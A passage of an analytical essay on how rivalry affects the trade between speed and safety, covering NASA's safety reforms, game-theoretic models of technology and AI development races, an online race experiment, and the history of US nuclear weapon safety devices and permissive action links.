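The race gave NASA the money and engineers to redesign a spacecraft in under two years, and a less prominent programme might have attracted less scrutiny from Congress or might have ended. But NASA has also reformed its safety organisation without a superpower rival. In 2003, more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. After investigators reported on the accident, all the safety panel's members resigned, according to Universe Today. NASA then appointed nine new ones under a new charter, as SpaceNews reported, and Congress required the panel to report every year and to examine NASA's safety culture. In 1958, the year it created NASA,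 Congress had also founded the Federal Aviation Agency after a series of mid-air collisions that involved no enemy. Accidents can evidently produce safety institutions without a rival, and NASA's first eight years suggest that having a rival may not be enough to produce them.

### What economists measured

People who want a new Sputnik moment often say that the Moon programme paid for itself through new technology. This is difficult to test, because NASA gave contracts to industries that might have grown anyway. To get around this, Kantor and Whalley identified which industries in which counties were already good at space work when Sputnik went up. They used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology as a list of what the race required, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. Using data from 1947 to 1992, they compared the growth of those industries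 with that of others, before and after the race began.

The space industries grew faster in places with this head start, with more employment, capital and value added (roughly, the value of what factories sell minus the cost of their materials). Each dollar of NASA contracts raised local manufacturing value added by about $1.60, similar to the effect of ordinary government spending. Kantor and Whalley found no sign that neighbouring firms became more productive by picking up NASA's technology. Their method leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories, other countries and everything outside manufacturing, so it may well miss some of the benefit. They called the economic effects "meaningful" in the 2023 version of the paper but "only modest" in the published version (Kantor and Whalley, 2025). Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic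 ones were narrower than people often assume.

These results are relevant to creative insecurity, the idea that a foreign threat pushes a country to innovate. The Soviet threat clearly produced a great deal of technical work, but much of it went to firms that already had the skills, and the gains stayed mostly within their industries.

The study provides very little information about safety, because none of its measures distinguishes a safe product from a dangerous one. Value added includes the wages of the workers who built the command module that burned and of those who later redesigned it, so an accident that leads to more paid work could even look like a benefit.

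### After the Moon landing

The money began to shrink before the goal was reached and kept shrinking afterwards. NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to 1.9 percent by 1970, and from 1975 to the end of the century it stayed between about 0.75 and 1 percent. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from about 411,000 in 1965 to 52,000 in 1988. But the institutions still exist. ARPA is now called DARPA, and NASA's safety panel scheduled a public meeting for August 2026.

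NASA has a new rival in China, which plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, but this rivalry has not brought a comparable surge of money. In September 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, promised to beat China back to the Moon while the Trump administration was proposing to cut the agency's budget from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Duffy*. Duffy thought the smaller sum would be enough because exploration would get a larger share of it. He promised to do the job safely, but added that "sometimes we can let safety be the enemy of making progress".

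The safety panel, by contrast, warned in its report for 2025 that staff losses would leave NASA with its smallest workforce since 1960 and weaken its technical oversight, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel also rated the planned Moon landing, Artemis III, as high risk because it depended on too many things nobody had done before, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reported in February 2026. It urged NASA not to let schedule pressure override "prudent risk reduction". Apollo's managers had no such independent panel in 1966. Today's panel can warn Congress and the public, but its role is only advisory.

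## How rivalry changes the trade between speed and safety

The Apollo fire probably had more than one cause, and the historical record is not enough to determine how much the race contributed. Formal models of technology races isolate the effect of rivalry by changing it and keeping everything else the same. They can show when a competitor gains by giving up safety for speed, though not how often real competitors are in that position.

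### A race between two teams

Much later work starts from the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for AI, but it fits any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first. Two teams compete to build the technology. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score builds the technology. The technology works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

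A disaster gives both teams a payoff of 0. If the technology is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much worse a team finds its rival's victory than its own. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, and one with enmity 1 finds the rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's safe victory.

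If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. We can find s by working out what happens if one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises the team's score by ε and its chance of winning by ε/μ, since a small change decides fewer races when capabilities vary widely. The technology is safe with probability s whoever wins, so winning instead of losing is worth s × 1 − s × (1 − e) = se, and the benefit of the cut is εse/μ. In the half of all races that the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a success worth 1 less likely by ε, which is a loss of ε/2 overall.

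The teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/2 and s = μ/(2e). Safety cannot exceed 1, so s = min(1, μ/(2e)), and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. For n = 2, this matches Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for n teams, s = μ/(en).

With μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives complete safety and no disasters. An enmity of 0.8 gives a safety level of s = 0.625 and a 37.5 percent chance of disaster. An enmity of 1 raises that chance to 50 percent and gives each team an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose complete safety. Neither team can reach the better outcome alone, because a team facing a completely safe rival gains by slightly reducing its own safety.

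In this model, enmity does no harm until it exceeds half of μ, after which the danger rises quickly. A mild rivalry may therefore be harmless, but a campaign to persuade the public that the rival's victory would be intolerable could be dangerous if it changes what the teams themselves want. More competitors also increase the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent.

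The model leaves out money, the main benefit people hope to get from having an enemy. But if extra funding raised both teams' capabilities by the same amount, they would choose the same s as before, because only the difference between their scores decides the race. This funding would bring the technology sooner without making it safer.

### Knowing where the rival stands

A country can know who its adversary is but have little idea how far the adversary has got, as the United States did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Armstrong and colleagues therefore worked out two further cases. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team then takes large risks because it has no other way to win. In the other, both teams know both capabilities. The stronger team always wins, but it has to reduce its safety level to the capability gap divided by enmity. Otherwise,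 the weaker team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Neither capability known | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
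| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If teams do know their own capabilities, whether hiding them from the rival also reduces the risk depends on the model's parameters. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both know both. With private knowledge, the risk is highest when both teams are weak. A wider range of capabilities makes that less likely, and it does so faster than it reduces the chance of a close race, which is the main source of risk when capabilities are public.

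In that model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the leader can lose. It calls a race decisive if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Revealing the rivals' positions has two opposite effects. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, and countries that discover they are close cut safety sharply to win. The second effect can be larger in a highly decisive race, because a small gain in speed can determine the winner. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the second effect becomes larger once a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that level, open knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does.

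Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile gap, which they believe led the United States to build over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented this buildup by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Sputnik is their opposite example, a public launch that showed two close competitors where they stood and set off a race. Both examples fit the model, but they mostly show how fast countries built things rather than how carefully. Because the model includes two opposite effects, it could also fit many other examples.

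The first atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had no clear benefit, and American, German and Soviet physicists went on publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the work became secret and hurried. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues judged this very unlikely, but some concern remained until the first test. That test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. A rival may prompt a hurried programme, but the rival's defeat evidently does not always slow it.

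The danger also grows if the loser can cause the disaster, for instance by testing an unsafe version before the winner finishes. Each team then bears part of the risk from the other's carelessness and gets less of the benefit from its own care. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives a 75 percent chance of disaster, instead of 50 percent, if both teams' precautions count equally, assuming μ = 1, full enmity, and that the higher score always wins.

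### When safer technology invites more risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions in which better safety technology makes a disaster more likely, although it seems an obvious way to reduce the danger without requiring rivals to trust each other. In their model, two states race over many rounds and gradually learn more about a technology. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but it is also the most likely to cause a disaster until the state has mastered the technology completely.

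In one example, enmity is a fairly low 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, neither state deploys anything while the gap between them lasts. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader uses the weaker version and the laggard still waits. Below 17 percent, both use the most powerful version they have. An invention that lowered the danger from 21 to 16 percent would make each use safer but raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start deploying. A much larger improvement would still reduce the overall chance.

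This is risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies. They would use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer simply reduces the risk. But in every case Stafford and colleagues examined, greater enmity either raised the overall risk or left it unchanged. They looked only at the least dangerous equilibrium for each set of conditions, and real rivals may well settle into a worse one.

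Their other surprising result is that two evenly matched competitors can be safer than a leader and a laggard when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a chance. The laggard knows too little to deploy safely and is too desperate to wait. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close race is the most dangerous kind when both sides know where they stand, but nobody in that model can wait and learn. Which result applies to a real technology depends largely on whether an extra year of work would teach its developers how to use it safely. Whether a lead gives developers time for safety, as is often claimed, also depends on this and on how the laggard reacts.

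Most of these results still hold when a disaster hurts only the state that deploys the technology. Stafford and colleagues mention the example of the United States during the Second World War, which accepted more than 15,000 deaths from aviation accidents on its own soil while its military changed rapidly from biplanes to jets.

### When danger stops a race

Several economists returned to the subject in 2026, with AI companies in mind. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can advance at any speed up to a maximum, and safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum. The firms face a continuing risk of disaster only while the more advanced one is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. A disaster would permanently end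 both firms' profits.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk per unit of time is below that amount, both firms find racing worth the danger, so they race. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up a larger amount of growth, (1 − g)α. When the risk is above this larger amount, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival races, so they cannot both keep racing. When the risk is between the two amounts, the firms may both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

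For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The firms race if the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time, may either race or pace if it is between 0.5 and 1, and do not race indefinitely if it is above 1. These cutoffs apply to a constant risk. If the risk grows as the firms move further beyond safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant. A disaster that both firms fear can thus restrain them much as a shared enemy would, but only if it is likely enough. Faster safety research also helps, because it reduces what the firms lose by waiting for it.

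Stronger competition can even make restraint easier here. As β rises towards α, the firms gain less by racing together, so a smaller danger is enough to make pacing possible. For this to work, each firm must see immediately when the other speeds up. If a firm can conceal its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and at moderate levels of risk a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that more knowledge could increase the danger in a decisive race between near equals. The results differ because a firm that can respond to what it learns can punish cheating, while a country making a single irreversible choice can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up.

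### Impatience, shared hazard and the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the reasons competitors hurry. The model covers three AI laboratories from the time AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that was best for the three laboratories together, the period would last 69 months and carry about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

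Gan then calculated how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For a racing laboratory the figure is 8.3 percent a month, measured as accumulated hazard. Impatience for the payoff accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and the shared hazard adds 0.50 because each laboratory ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for the remaining 7.5. Under a common rule, the figure would be 0.25 percent.

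The estimated size of the contest's effect partly reflects how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that racing laboratories use half of their computing power for research, then set the contest's strength to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for everything that the other two forces cannot explain. Its share of the extra risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the average drops to 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes slightly more important than the contest.

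In this model too, laboratories partly offset improvements in safety by speeding up. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but only to 66 percent once the laboratories sped up. A single laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. If one slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent. If all the laboratories published every finding immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the common pace, but in practice publication is late and incomplete.

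The laboratories in Gan's model race for a commercial prize rather than out of hostility, so removing a foreign enemy would not by itself stop them. An enemy could still make matters worse by adding a national prize to the commercial one.

### An experiment with paired players

All these results assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race by pairing online participants as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round. Against a safe opponent, Unsafe paid 2.4 and Safe paid 1, while against an unsafe opponent, Unsafe paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each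 round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything earned in the game. For someone who always chose Unsafe, this risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and it was half that for someone who chose Unsafe half the time. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

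The two main predictions that the researchers registered in advance both failed. People in the 90 percent group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60 percent group, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict who would choose it. Behaviour in the 10 percent group differed modestly from that in the other two, but the researchers added that group later, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

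The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was imitation. After an opponent had chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version of the main regression. The effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had planned beforehand. If the effect is real, a competitor's carelessness or caution can spread to its rival.

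The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was significant only when the regression included each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without it). In a simpler version of the regression, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn against reading them as causal.

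Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether rivalry makes people less careful than they would be alone. The unsafe option paid more in each round even without the prize, so some people might have chosen it without a rival. A comparison group working towards a fixed target, with the same payoffs and risks, would help settle this.

### When safety helps a team win

The race models have a similar weakness, since they tend to assume that a developer without a rival would be careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lone team always chooses complete safety because it gives up nothing by doing so. Even without a rival, real developers have budgets and deadlines, and they can be overconfident, as NASA was about oxygen. The models also assume that competitors know the odds of disaster. As a result, the models probably exaggerate the difference between having a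 rival and having none, at least for dangers that nobody has noticed.

These results depend mostly on the assumption that safety slows a team down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Suppose instead that it lowers the score by only a fraction, c. Cutting safety by ε then raises the score by cε, and the same steps as before give s = μ/(2ec), again with a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent when c is 1 to 37.5 percent when c is 0.8, and to zero when c is 0.5. If precautions don't slow a team at all, or help it win, both teams choose complete safety however much they hate each other. Money raised by fear of an enemy could therefore make a technology safer if it paid for precautions that cause less delay, although the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe might cancel part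 of the gain.

Safety often makes a product more reliable, and customers pay for reliability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the ability to verify AI systems' work as a competitive advantage, because buyers will want results they can trust. But the paper also predicts that competition will push companies towards releasing unverified systems when checking is expensive. It suggests that chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code spread first because people can check their output in seconds. Checking a long project that an AI system has carried out alone takes far more time, and a customer may never learn that something went wrong.

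A company in a race has good reason to fix the faults its customers notice, and a rival may make it fix them faster. It has much less reason to fix a fault that shows up only in a rare catastrophe, because that fault may not reduce sales until the catastrophe happens. Some precautions also make a product less dependable. In the always/never problem, for example, a device that prevents a weapon from detonating accidentally might also stop it from working when ordered.

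## Nuclear weapons: locks against people and protection against accidents

American weapons designers developed two kinds of protection for the same bombs. Accident devices guard against detonation in crashes and fires, and permissive action links (PALs) guard against unauthorised use. Either could stop a bomb from working when a commander needs it, so both face the always/never problem. Because the laboratories, the armed services and the Soviet enemy were the same in both cases, the dates when the devices entered the arsenal are unusually good evidence of which flaws an adversary encourages a country to fix.

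### From separate cores to sealed weapons

For most of their lives, the first atomic bombs could not cause an accidental nuclear explosion, because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. A bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 with a bomb aboard therefore posed no danger of a nuclear explosion. According to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), this practice ended because rising Cold War tension increased the risk of a first strike without warning, which would have left crews no time to assemble their weapons. From 1957 the services received "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material permanently inside. These weapons also needed less maintenance and were safer to handle, but adopting them for fear of a surprise attack meant giving up the separate core, which had been the surest protection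 against accidents.

Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, records that before the new design was ready, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, put older bombs on alert with their cores already loaded in the mechanism for inserting them during flight. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the weapons, did not know. Stevens spent three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the safety and firing systems of American weapons, and led much of its safety work.

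Once the core was in place, designers relied on switches to keep electricity away from the detonators. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, many of these switches were operated by a small motor when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. A loose wire could supply the same voltage, and a bored crew member might play with the control. In the late 1950s Sandia began adding environmental sensing devices, which close a circuit only when they detect the conditions of real use, such as a missile's acceleration.

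The Army objected that another switch would make its warheads less reliable. Stevens, who coordinated the programme from 1959, found that some Sandia project groups also resented the switch. Colleagues called the devices "goof-proofers", and Stevens heard that someone had told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

During the 1960s the Air Force kept some B-52s in the air around the clock, ready to attack. One of these bombers crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on January 24, 1961. Its right wing failed and it broke apart, releasing two hydrogen bombs. One fell free and smashed on the ground, while the other came down by parachute, much as it would have in a deliberate attack. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later found that the break-up and the fall had damaged or operated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms.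 Avoiding a catastrophe had depended on "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", and Jones knew of other flights on which short circuits or human error had left that kind of switch in the armed position.

Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to such an accident. Stevens writes that the modification kit was on its way to the Air Force when the aircraft crashed. The Air Force then took all bombs of that type off alert and stored them until crews had installed the kit. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that the services installed safety changes promptly.

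In 1962, the United States discovered two faults without a crash. After unloading four bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base, crews found the bombs' safety switches in the armed position. A seven-month investigation traced the fault to a loose nut that had caused a short circuit in the aircraft. Sandia also found that emissions from radio and radar equipment might operate a safety component in another type of bomb. The military immediately put those bombs into storage, and engineers redesigned the circuit. During some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, then, the United States withdrew weapons from alert to fix flaws that no enemy could have exploited. The repairs were fairly small, which must have made this easier.

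In January 1966, a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering radioactive material. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation, and searchers took until April to recover another bomb from the sea. In January 1968, a B-52 crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs.

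The day after the Thule crash, the United States permanently ended its airborne alert. The Soviet threat remained, but about 1,000 Minuteman missiles were by then ready to launch from underground silos, which probably made bombers in the air easier to give up. Ending the flights removed a class of accidents that no switch could have eliminated.

An accident at Thule could also have started a war, because the base was part of the system for detecting a Soviet attack. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, thought that a nuclear explosion there would have brought the United States very close to accidental war. An enemy can therefore give armed forces an extra reason to prevent accidents, one that airlines don't have.

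### One in a million

Since the 1950s, officials had tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limits of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs, the latter amounting to more than a one in five chance over thirty years. By the late 1960s, agencies were using figures that weren't comparable. Some applied to a single weapon and others to the whole arsenal, and some included the chance of a crash while others assumed a crash had happened.

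In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set limits, still in use, on the chance of a nuclear detonation in a weapon that has not yet received the signal that prepares it for arming. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. Stevens dates the work on these limits from 1967, so the Thule crash did not start it, though it may have hurried it.

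Walske also required weapons to be one-point safe. In a sealed weapon, conventional explosive surrounds the nuclear material and compresses it to produce a nuclear explosion. A crash or fire would probably set off that explosive at a single point. According to Brewer's *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, the chance that this produces a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. At Palomares the explosive scattered radioactive material but produced no nuclear yield, which is the result one-point safety is meant to ensure.

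The accident limit applies to each weapon in each accident, so the total risk depends on the number of accidents. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about one in 31,000. If each had involved four such weapons, as many as were involved at Palomares and Thule, the chance would have been about one in 8,000.

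Sandia's new safety department soon concluded that nobody could tell whether existing weapons met the limits. A clean record over a few dozen accidents was too little evidence, so the engineers started burning and crushing components. In the tests, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Analysts had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. According to Plummer and Greenwood, designers had been expecting a safety device to form out of charred insulation during the accident, instead of engineering one themselves.

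### Four principles

Between 1968 and 1972 Sandia developed Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), an approach based on isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence. A fire on a bomber shows how the first three work together. Damaged wiring may send current towards the detonators, but a barrier around the critical parts keeps it out (isolation). The barrier needs an opening because the weapon has to work when ordered, so a rugged mechanical switch called a strong link guards the way in. It opens the path only after receiving the weapon's unique signal, a pulse pattern that stray current would hardly ever imitate (incompatibility). If the fire becomes hot enough, the barrier and the switch will fail. Before that happens, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor with a low melting point, melts and disables the weapon (inoperability).

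Independence makes a figure like one in a million believable. Engineers can seldom show by testing that a single barrier fails only once in a million accidents, but they can show that it fails only once in a thousand. The chance that barriers A and B both fail is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails when A has failed. If A's failure doesn't change B's chance of failing, the result is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A third such barrier would make it one in a billion.

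Multiplying the two probabilities understates the risk if one event can defeat both barriers. Suppose that in 1 percent of the accidents that defeat A, the same blow or fire also defeats B. The chance of losing both is then about 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, plus roughly one in a million for unrelated failures. The total is about eleven times Walske's limit, although each barrier on its own is as good as before.

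Designers therefore use two strong links with different mechanisms and pulse patterns. Brewer suggests making barriers differ in function, timing and physical properties, and warns of the temptation to assume independence without technical evidence. According to Plummer and Greenwood, limited space meant that designers could not always give each strong link its own weak part. Ageing can also cause several failures at once. *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby, 2011) examines how the same deterioration might affect many weapons in an old stockpile.

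Similar arithmetic explains the services' fear of duds. If each strong link fails to open the path in one of every 1,000 legitimate attempts, a weapon with one strong link has a 0.1 percent chance of being a dud for this reason, and a weapon with two has a chance of about 0.2 percent. In this example, the second strong link makes an accidental nuclear explosion a thousand times less likely and adds about one dud per 1,000 weapons. That seems well worth it, but the officers responsible for readiness had to accept the extra duds to prevent a kind of explosion that had never happened.

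### Twenty years to half the stockpile

Almost every weapon of the 1970s needed some alteration to meet the new standard. Weaver writes that the Defense Department and the laboratories were reluctant to make such drastic and expensive changes, so ENDS came mostly as new weapons replaced old ones. The first bombs with ENDS entered the stockpile in 1976. In 1990, over two decades after engineers first recommended the approach, only half the stockpile had it.

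A small group at Sandia tried for much of that time to speed things up. Bob Peurifoy, who became director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He required ENDS in all new designs. He and his superior, Glenn Fowler, also asked for older weapons to be repaired or retired, but some Sandia managers objected that this would take money from research and imply that the laboratory had made mistakes. In 1974 Fowler sent the warning to the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter, which made it hard for officials to claim later that they had not been told.

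Don Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had moved to Washington, was among those who took offence. He had promoted both the environmental sensing devices and the PALs while at Sandia.

Starting in 1975, Stan Spray, who tested components at Sandia, showed burned circuit boards in briefings to visiting officials and officers. Stevens estimated that more than 5,000 people outside the laboratory had seen the briefings by 1990. Spray remembered most of his audience as receptive, but the budgets hardly changed.

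Two accidents in one week of September 1980 strengthened the engineers' case. In North Dakota, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. In Arkansas, a repairman dropped a wrench socket into the silo of a Titan II missile. The socket punctured a fuel tank, and hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman. Searchers recovered the warhead intact.

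The breakthrough took another decade. In 1988 a review led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had worked in the White House, criticised the management of the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried on alert. The next year Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's concerns and passed them to the energy secretary. After articles in the *Washington Post*, the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, took the missile off alert in June 1990.

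The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the whole stockpile. In December 1990 the Drell panel recommended ENDS throughout the stockpile, along with insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire. Drell told Congress that improvements had been slow because new weapons took priority over those already in service. Britain set up a review of its own weapons, which a minister told Parliament would consider the panel's findings (Hansard, 1991).

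Most of this history comes from the engineers who fought for the changes, and they may remember it as a struggle against short-sighted officials. Outsiders have given similar accounts. In a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, Blair (2014) agreed that the perceived need for readily usable weapons "overrode concerns for their safety". But Schlosser had interviewed Peurifoy at length, so his book is not entirely independent of the engineers' accounts.

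The Soviet threat cannot explain the whole delay. The Air Force had withdrawn the type of bomb involved in the Goldsboro accident for repair in 1961, a much tenser time than the mid-1970s, when the superpowers were negotiating arms control treaties. The size of the job explains the difference better, since a kit for one type of bomb is far cheaper than rebuilding most of an arsenal. The engineers also succeeded just as the Cold War was ending, so it is hard to tell how much their persistence mattered and how much the fading threat did.

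Readiness could take priority over safety even after the money for safety features had been spent. The B61-5, one of the earlier bombs with enhanced safety, went on alert in Europe aboard ageing F-4 aircraft that could not send the pulse pattern required by one of its strong links in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the pattern when they entered the PAL code, which he thought was as late as practicable. The Air Force instead left that strong link out of action from the moment of loading, so the bombs stood on alert with only one of their two barriers. If each barrier had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, the risk rose from one in a million to one in a thousand.

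### Locks for weapons in Europe

The PAL began as a device to prevent accidents. Environmental sensing devices did not work on demolition charges, because soldiers put these in place by hand and the charges never go through a distinctive acceleration or fall. Don Wilkes of Sandia therefore invented a switch operated by a coded series of electrical pulses. In 1960 his colleagues described it to Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, at a routine briefing.

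That December, Agnew travelled to Europe with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. The United States had begun placing weapons with allied forces on the condition that Americans kept custody of them. At airfields in Germany and Turkey, the inspectors saw allied aircraft ready to take off with working American bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry at a German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

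Agnew realised that Sandia's switch could give the Americans real control. Three official committees studied the idea in 1961, and some of their members or advisers thought guards were enough. The military services objected to the name "Prescribed Action Link" and had it changed to "Permissive Action Link". Stevens connects this to a bitter argument between civilian and military officials over control.

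On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), had an attached memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, about what a lock could achieve. It might stop a deranged individual, satisfy legal requirements and allies' concerns about American control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without orders during a crisis, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing precautions already gave some protection against a deranged individual, but no lock then available could fully protect a captured weapon. The Soviet Union was relevant only to the aim of making captured weapons useless, as one of several groups or powers that might seize one.

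Wiesner offered Kennedy five versions of a crash programme. The smallest covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on quick alert, and would finish in June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which would finish in August 1964 and cost about $23 million. Wiesner assured him that the devices would not make the weapons less reliable. If necessary, a higher headquarters could give the combination to the American officer in the field, restoring the old level of readiness. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) then put the programme ahead of almost everything else.

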